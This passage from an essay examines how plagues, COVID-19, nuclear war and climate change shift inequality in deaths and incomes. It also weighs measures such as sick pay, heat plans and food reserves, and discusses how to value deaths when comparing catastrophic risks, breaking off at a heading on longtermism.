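Link and Phelan concluded that money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections protect people from whatever is dangerous at the time. If a government removes one cause of illness, richer people will still find it easier to avoid the next one. The theory holds only if diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments keep changing. Otherwise, each cause a society removed would permanently narrow the health gap.

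Resources help in a catastrophe only if people can do something useful with them. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* cites evidence that relative inequality is largest for deaths that people can prevent by changing their behaviour. *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* found no mortality gap between men of different backgrounds who live in much the same conditions.

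*A Social History of Disease* (2016) argues that resources give little advantage when a disease is new, because nobody knows how to avoid it, and that a gap opens later, when some people learn about prevention or get treatment before others. COVID-19 in Sweden fits this pattern. *Waves of inequality* found that income made little or no difference to who needed intensive care in the first wave, but that the gap grew in later waves. Upper-middle-class Swedes had caught the virus early, on skiing trips to the Alps. But some other studies found large gaps from the start. Even when a virus is new, everyone may know that staying at home reduces infection, and richer people can more often afford to do so.

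A sudden threat leaves no time to use money or knowledge, but people may have used them years earlier to get good medical care or a solid house. These would help in an epidemic or under fallout, though not close to a nuclear explosion.

If a catastrophe killed an extra 300 in every 1,000 people among both rich and poor, the absolute gap between their death rates would not change, but the ratio would fall almost to 1. If it killed everyone, the death rates would be equal, and there would be no survivors whose incomes or recovery could differ. The order of deaths might still be unequal, since in a worldwide famine the people with the most food would probably die last.

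### How the Black Death reduced inequality

In *The Great Leveler*, the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only four kinds of violent shock have substantially reduced economic inequality over thousands of years: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Wars destroy property and lead governments to tax the rich heavily. In Japan, the richest 1% received about 20% of reported income in 1938 but only 6.4% in 1945. State collapse removes the taxes and privileges that elites live on. If a lord's income falls from 100 to 20 and a peasant's from 10 to 8, the ratio between them drops from 10 to 2.5, although both are poorer.

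Plague works differently, because it kills workers but leaves the land intact. A simple model in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times* (Alfani, 2022) shows the effect. Output depends on the amount of land, R, and labour, L:

output = A × R^α × L^β, where α + β = 1

A stands for technology, and α and β are the shares of output that go to landowners and workers. The rent for a unit of land, divided by the wage of one worker, is then:

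rent ÷ wage = (α ÷ β) × (L ÷ R)

If half the workers die, this ratio halves. With equal shares for land and labour, wages rise by 41% and rents fall by 29%.

The Black Death killed about half the people of Europe and the Mediterranean, and inequality fell afterwards in many places. The table gives Alfani's figures for the Gini index of wealth.

| Place | Before or during the plague | After |
|---|---|---|
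| Prato, Italy | 0.703 (1325) | 0.487 (1356) |
| Santa Maria Impruneta, Italy | 0.556 (1330) | 0.357 (1350) |
| Toulouse, France | 0.752 (1335) | 0.606 (1398) |
| Albi, France | 0.637 (1343) | 0.628 (1357) |
| Esslingen, Germany | 0.755 (about 1350) | 0.657 (1400) |

Real wages for unskilled workers rose in much of Europe. Most families divided property among several heirs. Many heirs sold land they could not farm, and workers with higher wages could buy it. In England, the share of households that could not afford a basic respectable standard of living fell from 41% in 1290 to 22% in 1381.

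The evidence on income inequality is weaker. One estimate for England puts the Gini index of income at 0.33 in both 1290 and 1381, but another estimate for 1290 is higher, which implies a fall. The effect also did not always last. Wealth in Prato was briefly more unequal in 1402 than before the plague.

Spain was an exception, with income inequality rising for about four decades. It had plenty of land and few people before the plague, so losing workers damaged trade and towns without relieving any shortage of land. In Mexico, epidemics and conquest may have reduced the population by more than 80% in some areas in the 16th century, yet real wages stagnated until the early 17th century. Scheidel thinks this was probably because the Spanish forced people to work.

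### Why later plagues had little effect

The plague of 1629–30 killed 30% to 35% of the people of northern Italy, but inequality there kept rising. Alfani compared five cities that had the plague with Cherasco, which escaped it, and found no clear difference in their inequality trends. Inequality did not fall even in Verona, where about 60% of people died. In Ivrea, where records are unusually detailed, inequality fell during the epidemic but by 1632 was higher than before it.

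By then, rich families had learned to protect their estates from sudden deaths. Many used a legal arrangement that passed property undivided between generations. Wages didn't rise either, even in Milan, where the plague killed 46% of the population. Alfani suggests that demand for workers fell along with the supply. The plague killed skilled craftsmen and business owners, investors moved their money from workshops into land, and competitors in northern Europe took over markets.

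Alfani accepts that the Black Death reduced inequality, but objects that Scheidel doesn't explain why so few other epidemics did. That objection seems right. *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Times* finds that inequality grew almost everywhere in Europe between about 1300 and 1800, except in the century after the Black Death. A very high death toll can make incomes more equal, but laws and labour markets strongly affect whether it does.

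Inequality can also fall simply because poor people die. Suppose that 40 of 100 households earn 10 and the other 60 earn 30. If an epidemic kills everyone in 20 of the poor households and 6 of the others, the poor share falls from 40% to 27% and the Gini index from 0.22 to 0.16, even though nobody earns more. Alfani suspects that something like this happened in the Republic of Venice, where the share of households without property fell from 3.9% in 1600 to 2.3% in 1650. Wages had not risen, and poor people were probably more likely to die.

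### Did plague kill the weak and the poor?

The Black Death killed so many people that historians long assumed it killed at random. DeWitte and Wood (2008), in *Selectivity of Black Death mortality with respect to preexisting health*, tested this by checking skeletons for four kinds of bone damage or deformation that can result from infection or poor nutrition early in life. They examined 490 plague victims from a London cemetery and 291 people buried in two Danish towns before the plague, according to Science News' *The Black Death chose its victims selectively*.

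People who were already frail were more likely to die of plague, but frailty probably made less difference to plague deaths than to deaths in normal times. If so, the Black Death widened the absolute gap in death rates between frail and healthy people but reduced the ratio. This evidence compares plague deaths in London with normal deaths in Danish towns, and the places may have differed in other ways.

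Godde, DeWitte and colleagues (2025) write in *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* that later research mostly agrees that frail people were at greater risk. However, they cite a study of 17th-century Italy in which less frail people were more likely to die of plague.

Frailty is also a poor guide to income, because it depends on age as well as living conditions. Written records give better evidence on class. From the 15th century, plague increasingly killed the poor. They lived in crowded homes, and officials often confined them in places where infection spread. But wealth gave limited protection in the worst outbreaks. In 1656–57, plague killed 40% of the members of Genoa's ruling councils.

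Higher wages did not clearly make the survivors of the Black Death healthier. *More continuity than change following the Black Death epidemic in medieval Cambridge* (Robb, Dittmar and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 signs of health, diet and activity in skeletons from before and after the plague. Tuberculosis, defects in childhood tooth growth and age at death did not change significantly. Some other signs changed, but often because the later burials included more residents of a charitable hospital. By contrast, *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England* found fewer signs of childhood malnutrition in teeth from after the plague. Diets may therefore have improved in some places without improving overall health much, perhaps because plague and other infections kept returning.

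### COVID-19 and incomes

COVID-19 killed too small a share of people to make workers scarce, and Alfani (2020) expected it to increase inequality and poverty. Deaton (2021), in *COVID-19 and Global Income Inequality*, found that in 2020 the 97 poorest countries lost an average of 5% of their income per person, while the 96 richest lost 10%. Inequality between countries fell slightly faster than forecasters had expected before the pandemic when each country counted equally, but rose slightly when countries were weighted by population.

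An invented example shows how both can be true.

| Country | Population | Income per person before | Income per person after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and rich | 5 million | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Large and rich | 300 million | $40,000 | $39,000 |
| Large and poor | 1 billion | $6,000 | $5,400 |
| Small and poor | 5 million | $3,000 | $3,000 |

If each country counts equally, the ratio of average income in the rich countries to that in the poor countries falls from 11.1 to 10. If each person counts equally, the ratio rises from 6.7 to 7.3, because the large poor country loses 10% of its income and the large rich one loses only 2.5%.

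India contributed most to the rise in weighted inequality. Its income per person fell by about 10%, and the rise disappears if India is excluded. The IMF's *Examining income inequality* (2021) reaches the same conclusion. China's economy grew, but this had little effect because China was already near the middle of the world's income distribution. The unweighted result depends on Macao, which has fewer than 700,000 people. Its income per person fell by more than half when tourists stopped visiting its casinos, and unweighted inequality also rises if Macao is excluded.

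The weighted result is the better guide to what happened to people, though it still treats everyone in a country as having the same income. Deaton also relied on forecasts from October 2020. In 2022, Daniel Mahler and colleagues at the World Bank used household surveys to include differences within countries, and estimated that the pandemic had raised the global Gini index by about 0.007 in 2020 and pushed about 90 million more people into extreme poverty. Most of the increase in inequality came from gaps between countries.

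Governments could keep people who lost work from losing income. In the United States, a poverty rate that counts government aid fell from about 12% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022, after most of the emergency aid had ended. But poorer Americans were still more likely to die of COVID-19.

The recovery from COVID-19 was more unequal than the first year suggested. Rich countries got vaccines earlier and could borrow more cheaply. The World Bank reported in 2024 that about a third of the 75 countries eligible for its cheapest loans were still poorer than before the pandemic.

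### Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change compared

The table gives the most likely pattern for each hazard. The entries on income and recovery after a nuclear war are mostly inference, because no comparable event has occurred.

| | Who dies | Income among survivors | Who recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People near targets, often in rich countries, then people without food | Could become more or less equal | Probably undamaged countries that can grow food |
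| Pandemic | Depends on the disease, people's ages and access to care | Probably less equal, unless a very large share of workers die | Countries with early vaccines and money for aid |
| Climate change | Mostly people in hot, poor countries | Probably less equal between countries | Richer and cooler countries |

A nuclear war would reduce the wealth of the rich by destroying a great deal of property, as the world wars did. But it could be over in hours, without the mass armies and years of high taxes that helped to reduce inequality in the 20th century. Unlike the Black Death, nuclear winter would also leave some farmland too cold to grow crops. In the model above, if 30% of workers died and cold made 60% of the land useless, the ratio of rent to wages would rise by 75%. Owners of land that could still grow crops would gain while labourers went hungry, unless governments rationed food or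 seized land.

Climate change also damages farmland, but it doesn't kill enough people to make labour scarce. Noah Diffenbaugh and Marshall Burke estimated in 2019 that warming had already made the gap in income per person between the world's richest and poorest countries about 25% larger than it would otherwise have been. Their estimate depends on a disputed statistical link between temperature and economic growth, but most studies find that hot, poor countries lose more. Recovery would also be harder than after a single disaster, because another drought or flood could come before poor households had replaced what they lost in the last one.

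## Which measures reduce both the deaths and the inequality?

A measure can save many lives and still widen the gap in death rates, because better-off people often benefit first. Sick pay, cash transfers and heat plans that include visits to vulnerable people probably reduce both deaths and inequality. Food reserves and resilient foods might save far more lives in a nuclear winter, but nobody has tested them on that scale.

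### How a life-saving measure can widen the gap

In 2000 Cesar Victora and colleagues proposed that new health programmes usually reach richer people first, so that inequality rises before it falls. They called this the inverse equity hypothesis and supported it with evidence on child health in Brazil. The effect on each group depends on three things:

deaths prevented per 1,000 people = death rate × uptake × effectiveness

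Suppose a catastrophe kills 2 in 1,000 better-off people and 4 in 1,000 worse-off people, and a measure halves the risk for anyone who uses it.

| | Uptake, better-off | Uptake, worse-off | Deaths, better-off | Deaths, worse-off | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0% | 0% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Better-off first | 80% | 20% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Nearly everyone | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
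| Worse-off first | 20% | 80% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

When better-off people take up the measure first, fewer people die in both groups but the gap widens. In this example, the gap narrows only if uptake among worse-off people is more than half that among better-off people, and the ratio falls only if uptake is higher among worse-off people. If the two groups are the same size, reaching worse-off people first also prevents 50% more deaths than reaching better-off people first, with the same number of users, because worse-off people are at higher risk.

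In 2013, Theo Lorenc and colleagues reviewed evidence on which public health measures widen inequality. They found that media campaigns sometimes widened it, while higher tobacco prices and free resources tended to narrow it. They had little data for many types of measure, but the pattern makes sense because advice helps most when people have the time and money to follow it.

### Sick pay, cash and vaccine factories

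Paid sick leave lets infected people stay home without losing wages. Stefan Pichler and colleagues compared American states before and after they required employers to provide it, and found that flu-like illness fell by about 11% in the first year. They also studied the emergency sick leave that Congress introduced in March 2020. States where workers gained a new right to leave each had about 400 fewer reported COVID-19 cases a day.

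Low-paid workers are the least likely to have sick pay already, so a general right to it should help them most. But the 2020 law exempted companies with 500 or more employees, which left out many supermarket and fast-food workers. Sick pay also doesn't help street vendors and day labourers, who have no employer to pay it.

Cash transfers can reach those workers. In 2023, Aaron Richterman and colleagues reported that government cash programmes in 37 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2019 were associated with a 20% lower risk of death among women and an 8% lower risk among children under five, but no clear change among men. Most of these programmes ran in ordinary years. In a pandemic, cash could also reduce infections by letting people obey a lockdown without going hungry, though that benefit is harder to measure.

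Regional vaccine production is meant to stop poor countries from waiting behind rich ones for doses. African countries import about 99% of their vaccines, and the African Union wants the continent to make 60% of them by 2040. The case for this grew stronger in 2021, when India largely stopped exporting COVID-19 vaccines to protect its own people, cutting many poor countries off from their main supplier.

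A nearby factory also needs contracts that keep enough doses in the region during a pandemic, and buyers between pandemics so that it can stay open. In 2021 the South African company Aspen bottled Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but some of the doses went to Europe. Aspen then gained the right to sell the vaccine in Africa under its own brand, but received no orders because vaccines had become plentiful. A country with a factory could also ban exports to its neighbours, as India did.

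### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Countries cannot put it into effect until they agree on its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Under this system, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop using this material.

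Under the treaty, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it free, and WHO would distribute it according to need. Companies made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. A fifth of that would have been about 2.2 billion doses, roughly twice what the international sharing scheme COVAX had delivered by mid-January 2022. The treaty could prevent many of the deaths caused by unequal access to vaccines if the doses came early enough.

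Countries disagree about how firmly to tie sharing pathogens to sharing vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African countries want access and benefits to be on an equal footing. They propose a "federated model" in which samples and data stay with countries or regional centres. To use them, manufacturers would have to accept a data access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

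One objection is that companies could get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan replied that other sources would not provide timely and traceable access, and that countries share faster when they can see what they get in return. Conditions on access are the main leverage poor countries have, but delay leads to deaths. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Contracts signed before an outbreak would preserve most of the leverage without slowing the response.

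Many details are also unsettled. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes talks in September on which pathogens the annex should cover, what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and sequence databases should take part.

By mid-November, negotiators had held nine rounds without agreement, although one co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They plan further rounds in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for finishing the annex. Sixty countries would then have to ratify the treaty before it took effect. The United States, where several large vaccine makers are based, pulled out of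 the negotiations in January 2025.

### Heat action plans

Ahmedabad, a city in western India, adopted a heat action plan in 2013, three years after a heatwave caused about 1,300 excess deaths there. Officials warn residents by text message and other media, train medical staff to treat heatstroke, and provide drinking water and cool places to rest. Jeremy Hess and colleagues compared the summers of 2014 and 2015 with those from 2007 to 2010. They estimated in 2018 that the plan prevented about 1,190 deaths a year, with a range of 162 to 2,218. On days that reached 47°C, the death rate was 2.34 times normal before the plan and 1.25 times normal afterwards.

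The Ahmedabad study had no comparison city, so rising incomes or better medical care could explain some of the improvement. It also covered the city as a whole, so it does not show whether poor residents gained most. Evidence on that comes from Montreal, where Tarik Benmarhnia and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a heat plan prevented about 2.5 deaths per hot day. The benefit was larger among older people and in neighbourhoods where residents had less education.

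Warnings alone may achieve little. In a 2018 study of 20 American cities, Kate Weinberger and colleagues found that official heat alerts clearly lowered death rates only in Philadelphia, by about 4%. Philadelphia also asks volunteers to check on neighbours and stops companies from cutting off power and water during heatwaves. These measures may explain the difference, and they help people who could not protect themselves with a warning alone.

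Air conditioning is more effective, but its benefits are shared much less equally. Alan Barreca and colleagues found in 2016 that the effect of very hot days on American death rates had fallen by about 75% since 1960, mostly because people installed air conditioning at home. Richer households usually install it first, so without subsidies for equipment and electricity, it is likely to widen the gap between rich and poor in hot countries. Reflective roof paint cools a tin-roofed home much less, but it costs little and needs no power.

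In a 2021 WHO survey of 84 countries, only 33% had heat warning systems that used climate information, according to GHHIN, an international network on heat and health. GHHIN also reports an estimate that introducing such systems worldwide could save about 98,000 lives a year, roughly a seventh of the heat deaths Killick estimated for 2023. The results from American cities suggest that warnings would save this many lives only if they came with practical help.

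All 59 national climate adaptation plans submitted to the UN from 2021 to 2024 identify health as vulnerable, and 90% include at least one action to protect it, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Adapting to Climate Related Health Risks* (2026). A planned action may still lack money or staff. For Europe, WHO now recommends emergency warnings along with changes to cities, workplaces and health systems. It expects up to 120,000 heat deaths a year there by 2050 without effective action, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Extreme Heat Deaths Mount in Europe, WHO Urges Urban Redesign*.

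WHO also compares heat warnings with other spending. Its *Global benefits and costs of prioritized actions on climate change and health* (2026) assesses the health, environmental and economic effects of expanding six measures. PreventionWeb's *COP29 special report on climate and health* says WHO estimated in 2024 that five measures would save almost 2 million lives a year and return $4 for each dollar spent. Heat warnings would account for only about 5% of those lives if the estimate of 98,000 is right. The five measures also include clean household energy, which should reduce inequality because mainly poor families cook with wood, charcoal or dung.

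WRI's *Early Climate Health Investments Generate 68-Fold Gains in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports that services using weather and climate information to protect health return $4 to $68 per dollar invested. The title uses the highest figure, but the range is too wide to predict what any one country would gain. Dollar returns also do not show whether the benefits go to rich or poor people.

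### Food reserves, trade and resilient foods

Adaptation could prevent most of the famine in models of nuclear winter, but much of that adaptation would require methods that people have used only on a smaller scale or in better conditions.

| Measure | What people have done | What only models or calculations support |
|---|---|---|
| Grain reserves | Stored several months' supply | Feeding a large country for almost two years under strict rationing |
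| Limits on export bans | Protected purchases of food aid | Keeping trade going after very large harvest losses |
| Crop relocation | Ploughed up pasture in wartime | Growing enough food in a nuclear winter |
| Resilient foods | Farmed seaweed, made sugar from wood and protein from bacteria | Expanding production fast enough to feed billions |

Food reserves are the simplest of these measures, and could also help after an eruption or simultaneous harvest failures. However, they are very unevenly distributed. China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks, while many poor countries that depend on imports have only small reserves.

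A person needs roughly 220 kg of grain a year for 2,100 kcal a day. A one-year reserve for the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries would therefore be about 154 million tonnes, or around 5% of the world's annual cereal harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $39 billion, excluding storage. Governments would have to buy it gradually, because a sudden purchase would raise prices for the people the reserve was meant to protect. Large rice purchases by the Philippines helped push up prices in 2008.

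Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated in 2012 that export bans and other government attempts to shield domestic markets caused about 45% of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30% of the rise in wheat prices. In 2022, members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to restrict exports of food that the UN's World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid. The organization's rules still allow temporary export bans during critical food shortages, so the rules would probably do little to keep ordinary trade going in a nuclear winter.

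Farmers can change what they grow fairly quickly. Britain increased its area of cropland by about half between 1939 and 1944, mostly by ploughing up grassland. But British farmers had normal weather, fuel and fertiliser. After a nuclear war, farmers would have to move crops while temperatures were changing from year to year, perhaps without enough seed of the right varieties.

People already know how to produce some resilient foods. Farmers grow tens of millions of tonnes of seaweed a year, and Germany and the Soviet Union made sugar from wood in the 20th century. Companies make bacterial protein mainly for animals, though Singapore approved one kind for people in 2022. Nobody has shown that factories and farms could expand production quickly during a catastrophe. Even if they did, Asal and colleagues' calculations suggest that the poorest people might not be able to afford the food. Pilot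 plants in countries that import most of their food would test the technology where people would need it most.

### Island refuges

Several studies identify islands as promising places where an organised society might survive. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries in 2022 and found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu had the best prospects in a nuclear winter. In 2021 Nick King and Aled Jones ranked places that might withstand a collapse of global society, putting New Zealand first, followed by Iceland, Britain, Australia and Ireland. Their ranking did not focus on nuclear war, in which Britain would be a likely target.

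New Zealand exports large amounts of food, but it does not currently grow enough frost-resistant crops to feed its own population in a nuclear winter. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, calculated which mix of these crops would provide everyone with 8,686 kilojoules (about 2,080 kcal) and 81 g of protein a day from the least land. Wheat and carrots were the most efficient combination. At current levels of production, the country's frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short of this requirement even without a nuclear winter, and 71% short in the 150 Tg case, when harvests fall by 61%.

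New Zealand could still have enough food for its people despite these shortfalls. The country's food exports contain 3.9 times as much energy as its people eat, enough for about 20 million people. If that supply also fell by 61%, it could feed about 7.8 million, more than the population of 5.1 million. But most of the exports are dairy products, and farms and dairies depend on imported diesel, fertiliser, seed and machine parts. Wilson and colleagues assumed that all trade would stop, including with Australia. Continued trade with Australia would help, but a long fuel shortage could make even the remaining harvest hard to collect and distribute.

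Almost everyone else would be excluded. Even 7.8 million people is only about 0.1% of humanity, and New Zealand would have to feed its own residents first. Its border controls during the COVID-19 pandemic saved many lives, but they also kept out citizens. Returning New Zealanders had to enter a lottery for places in quarantine, and in 2022 a court ruled that this had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to return.

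Wealthy people can buy entry to a possible island refuge before a catastrophe. New Zealand, for example, has offered residence since April 2025 to people who invest at least NZ$5 million in the country. An island refuge might preserve knowledge and institutions and make human extinction less likely, but it would do little to reduce the global death toll and would probably make survival more unequal. Neighbouring Pacific countries would benefit more if New Zealand planned to share food, fuel and medical care with them.

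### Preventing nuclear war or preparing for it

In November 2026, over 100 medical journals published an editorial calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons. The editors of 12 journals wrote it with the World Association of Medical Editors and leaders of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. They ask for "a verifiable, deadline-driven agreement" and urge every country to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, according to nuclear-news' *Over 100 medical journals call for nuclear weapons elimination* (2026).

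The medical argument is that doctors must prevent what they cannot treat. IPPNW (2026) told a December conference on the treaty that no health system could respond meaningfully to even one nuclear explosion. Speakers at the Pugwash workshop reached a similar conclusion. This is reasonable for a large war but too sweeping for a single explosion.

Prevention also protects people whether or not they are rich, well informed or able to reach a shelter. Halving the chance of a war would save as many lives on average as halving its death toll, and would also reduce injuries. Medical evidence has helped prevention efforts before. Bivens (2026) recalls in *Critical Condition* that dentists collected more than 320,000 baby teeth to show that radioactive strontium from weapons tests was building up in children. The results added to public pressure for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

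However, none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined the prohibition treaty, and many of their governments believe that the weapons deter attacks. Vilhelmsson and Baum support efforts to prevent war but argue that governments should not rely on prevention alone, particularly while arsenals are expected to grow. They recommend stockpiling food, water, vaccines and other medicines, training local communities, and setting up emergency hospitals in rural areas that are unlikely to be targets. Countries that were not attacked might be best able to organise help.

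Preparation could make leaders more willing to risk a war if it made one seem survivable. Partly for this reason, many American doctors in the early 1980s refused to join a Pentagon plan to reserve civilian hospital beds for military casualties. The objection is much weaker for food reserves in countries without nuclear weapons, which cannot start a nuclear war and might need the food after a volcanic eruption anyway. These countries have good reason to prepare and to press for disarmament. The poorest would need outside money to prepare.

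Governments will soon have better evidence for these decisions. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 independent scientists to examine the effects of nuclear war over days, weeks and decades. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* states that the panel will submit a comprehensive report to the Assembly in 2027. The report is to cover climate, radiation, farming, ecosystems, public health and the world economy, at local, regional and global scales. Inequality is not a separate topic, but the panel includes public health experts and social scientists who could examine it.

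## How much should inequality count when catastrophic risks are compared?

How much inequality should count depends mainly on how analysts value the deaths of people who differ in wealth, age and health, and on whether they count people who would never be born if humanity died out. Inequality can change which risk deserves the most money if only living people count, but it makes almost no difference if every possible future person counts equally.

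### Expected deaths

To compare a rare disaster with a common disease, analysts multiply the disaster's probability by the number of people it would kill. A disaster with a 0.1% annual chance of killing 500 million people has an expected toll of 500,000 deaths a year. WHO estimated that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. Africa accounts for 95% of malaria deaths, according to allAfrica's *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress* (2026).

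The two totals are similar, but the evidence for them is very different. Health workers record malaria deaths, even if they miss many. The Democratic Republic of Congo recorded 29,938 in 2025 (Boechat 2026, *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025*). The rare event kills nobody in almost every year, so its yearly average depends on a probability that nobody can observe. The table shows how little we would learn about that probability from 80 years without such an event, which is roughly the time since the first nuclear weapons.

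| Yearly chance | Chance of 80 years without the event | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 500,000 |
| 1% | 45% | 5 million |

In each of these cases, 80 years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising, but expected deaths range from less than a tenth of malaria's toll to about eight times that toll.

Forecasters disagree too. In the 2022 tournament that also produced forecasts of engineered pandemics, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of human extinction, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median specialist gave 20% and 6%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Even if every such catastrophe killed only 10% of people, spreading the risk evenly over the period would give about 950,000 expected deaths a year on the superforecasters'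 figures and 2.1 million on the specialists'. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an earlier version of Clancy's report, explains that the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They could not do the same for the 2100 forecasts, which nobody can check in time.

Pandemics have a longer record, but most of their expected deaths come from events larger than any in recent experience. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year and found an average of 2.5 million deaths from respiratory pandemics. Half of the simulated outbreaks killed about 120 people each. The 1.4% that killed more than 50 million accounted for 68% of all deaths.

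A small error in the frequency of the largest pandemics would therefore change the average considerably. The simulations also assume that people would respond to an enormous pandemic much as they have to smaller ones. The toll could be lower with strict quarantines or far higher if society collapsed. The model leaves out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, so Madhav and colleagues treat their average as a lower bound.

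On this evidence, pandemics probably cause more expected deaths than malaria. Money spent on pandemics still might not save more lives, because many precautions against them, unlike bed nets, have no proven effect.

### Four ways to value a death

Suppose a fund can afford only one of two programmes. One would save 1,000 people in a rich country, each with 15 healthy years left. The other would save 800 people in a poor country, each with 35 healthy years left. For the table, suppose also that people in the rich country would pay 30 times as much as people in the poor country to avoid the same risk, and that one method gives people in the poor country double weight.

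| Method | Rich country | Poor country | Preferred programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life equally | 1,000 | 800 | Rich country |
| Willingness to pay | $10 billion | $270 million | Rich country |
| Extra weight for the worse off | 1,000 | 1,600 | Poor country |
| Years of healthy life | 15,000 | 28,000 | Poor country |

Counting every life equally is simple and treats nobody as worth less than anyone else. The best objection is that everyone dies eventually, so saving a life means giving someone more time. An equal count gives the same weight to an extra month for a dying person as to another 70 years for a child.

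Economists measure willingness to pay by asking people how much they would spend to reduce a small risk, or by inferring it from their behaviour. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This method makes sense when a community is spending its own money. A poor country might reasonably prefer schools to a very expensive safety measure.

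Differences in willingness to pay between countries, however, largely reflect wealth. Madhav's team expects an average of 580,000 pandemic deaths a year in sub-Saharan Africa and 71,000 in the United States, where income per person is about 17 times as high. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, the American deaths count in total for about twice as much as the African ones, although there are an eighth as many. In 1995 a draft chapter for the UN's climate panel valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and one in a poor country at about $150,000. Several governments, including India's, objected.

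Prioritarianism, a view the philosopher Derek Parfit helped develop, gives more weight to a benefit when it goes to someone who is worse off. It does not value equality for its own sake. If a catastrophe killed mostly rich people, the gap between rich and poor might narrow, but a prioritarian would see no gain in that because nobody would be better off.

The difficulty with prioritarianism is choosing the weight. In the example, any weight above 1.25 favours the poor country, and no measurement can show whether 1.25 is too high or too low. A weight of 2 would also justify saving 501 poor people instead of 1,000 richer ones, which many people would find hard to accept.

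Counting years of healthy life gives more weight to the young. This matters for pandemics because people aged 20 to 59 account for about half of the expected deaths in Madhav and colleagues' simulations, a much younger pattern than COVID-19's. The main objection to the method is that it discriminates against disabled people. If a condition has a disability weight of 0.3, saving someone who will go on living with it adds only 0.7 healthy years for each year of life. In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing medical care, partly because the plan might break disability law.

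Willingness to pay seems the worst of the four for comparing catastrophes, because a global comparison should not count people less for being poor. A sensible analyst would report deaths and healthy years lost separately, then show how much extra weight on the worse off would change the ranking.

### Why extinction might be far worse

All four methods count only people who are alive when the catastrophe happens or soon afterwards. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Judged by death toll, they would be right, because with today's population the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people and killing everyone would add only about 82 million.

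Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because survivors could rebuild and extinction would end human history. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He expected agreement from classical utilitarians, who would regret the lost happiness, and from others who would regret the lost achievements in science, art and morality, including progress towards a just world community.

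The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on this argument in 2013. If humanity stays on Earth but survives for as long as it can, 10¹⁶ people might still be born. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His case rests on duties between generations as well as on adding up future happiness. Longtermists are people who think the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most.

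If extinction is counted as a loss of 10¹⁶ lives, inequality among the living has almost no effect on the comparison. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 500 million of the world's poorest people, and each death counts ten times as much as a richer person's. The weighted loss is 5 billion lives, or 0.00005% of 10¹⁶. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.00005 percentage points would be worth as much as preventing that catastrophe. Raising the weight from ten to 100 would increase the weighted loss to only 0.0005% of 10¹⁶.

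Longtermists can still care about inequality if it might last. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a future that is permanently and badly flawed, so a worldwide caste system that nobody could overthrow might qualify.

### Does the longtermist calculation work?

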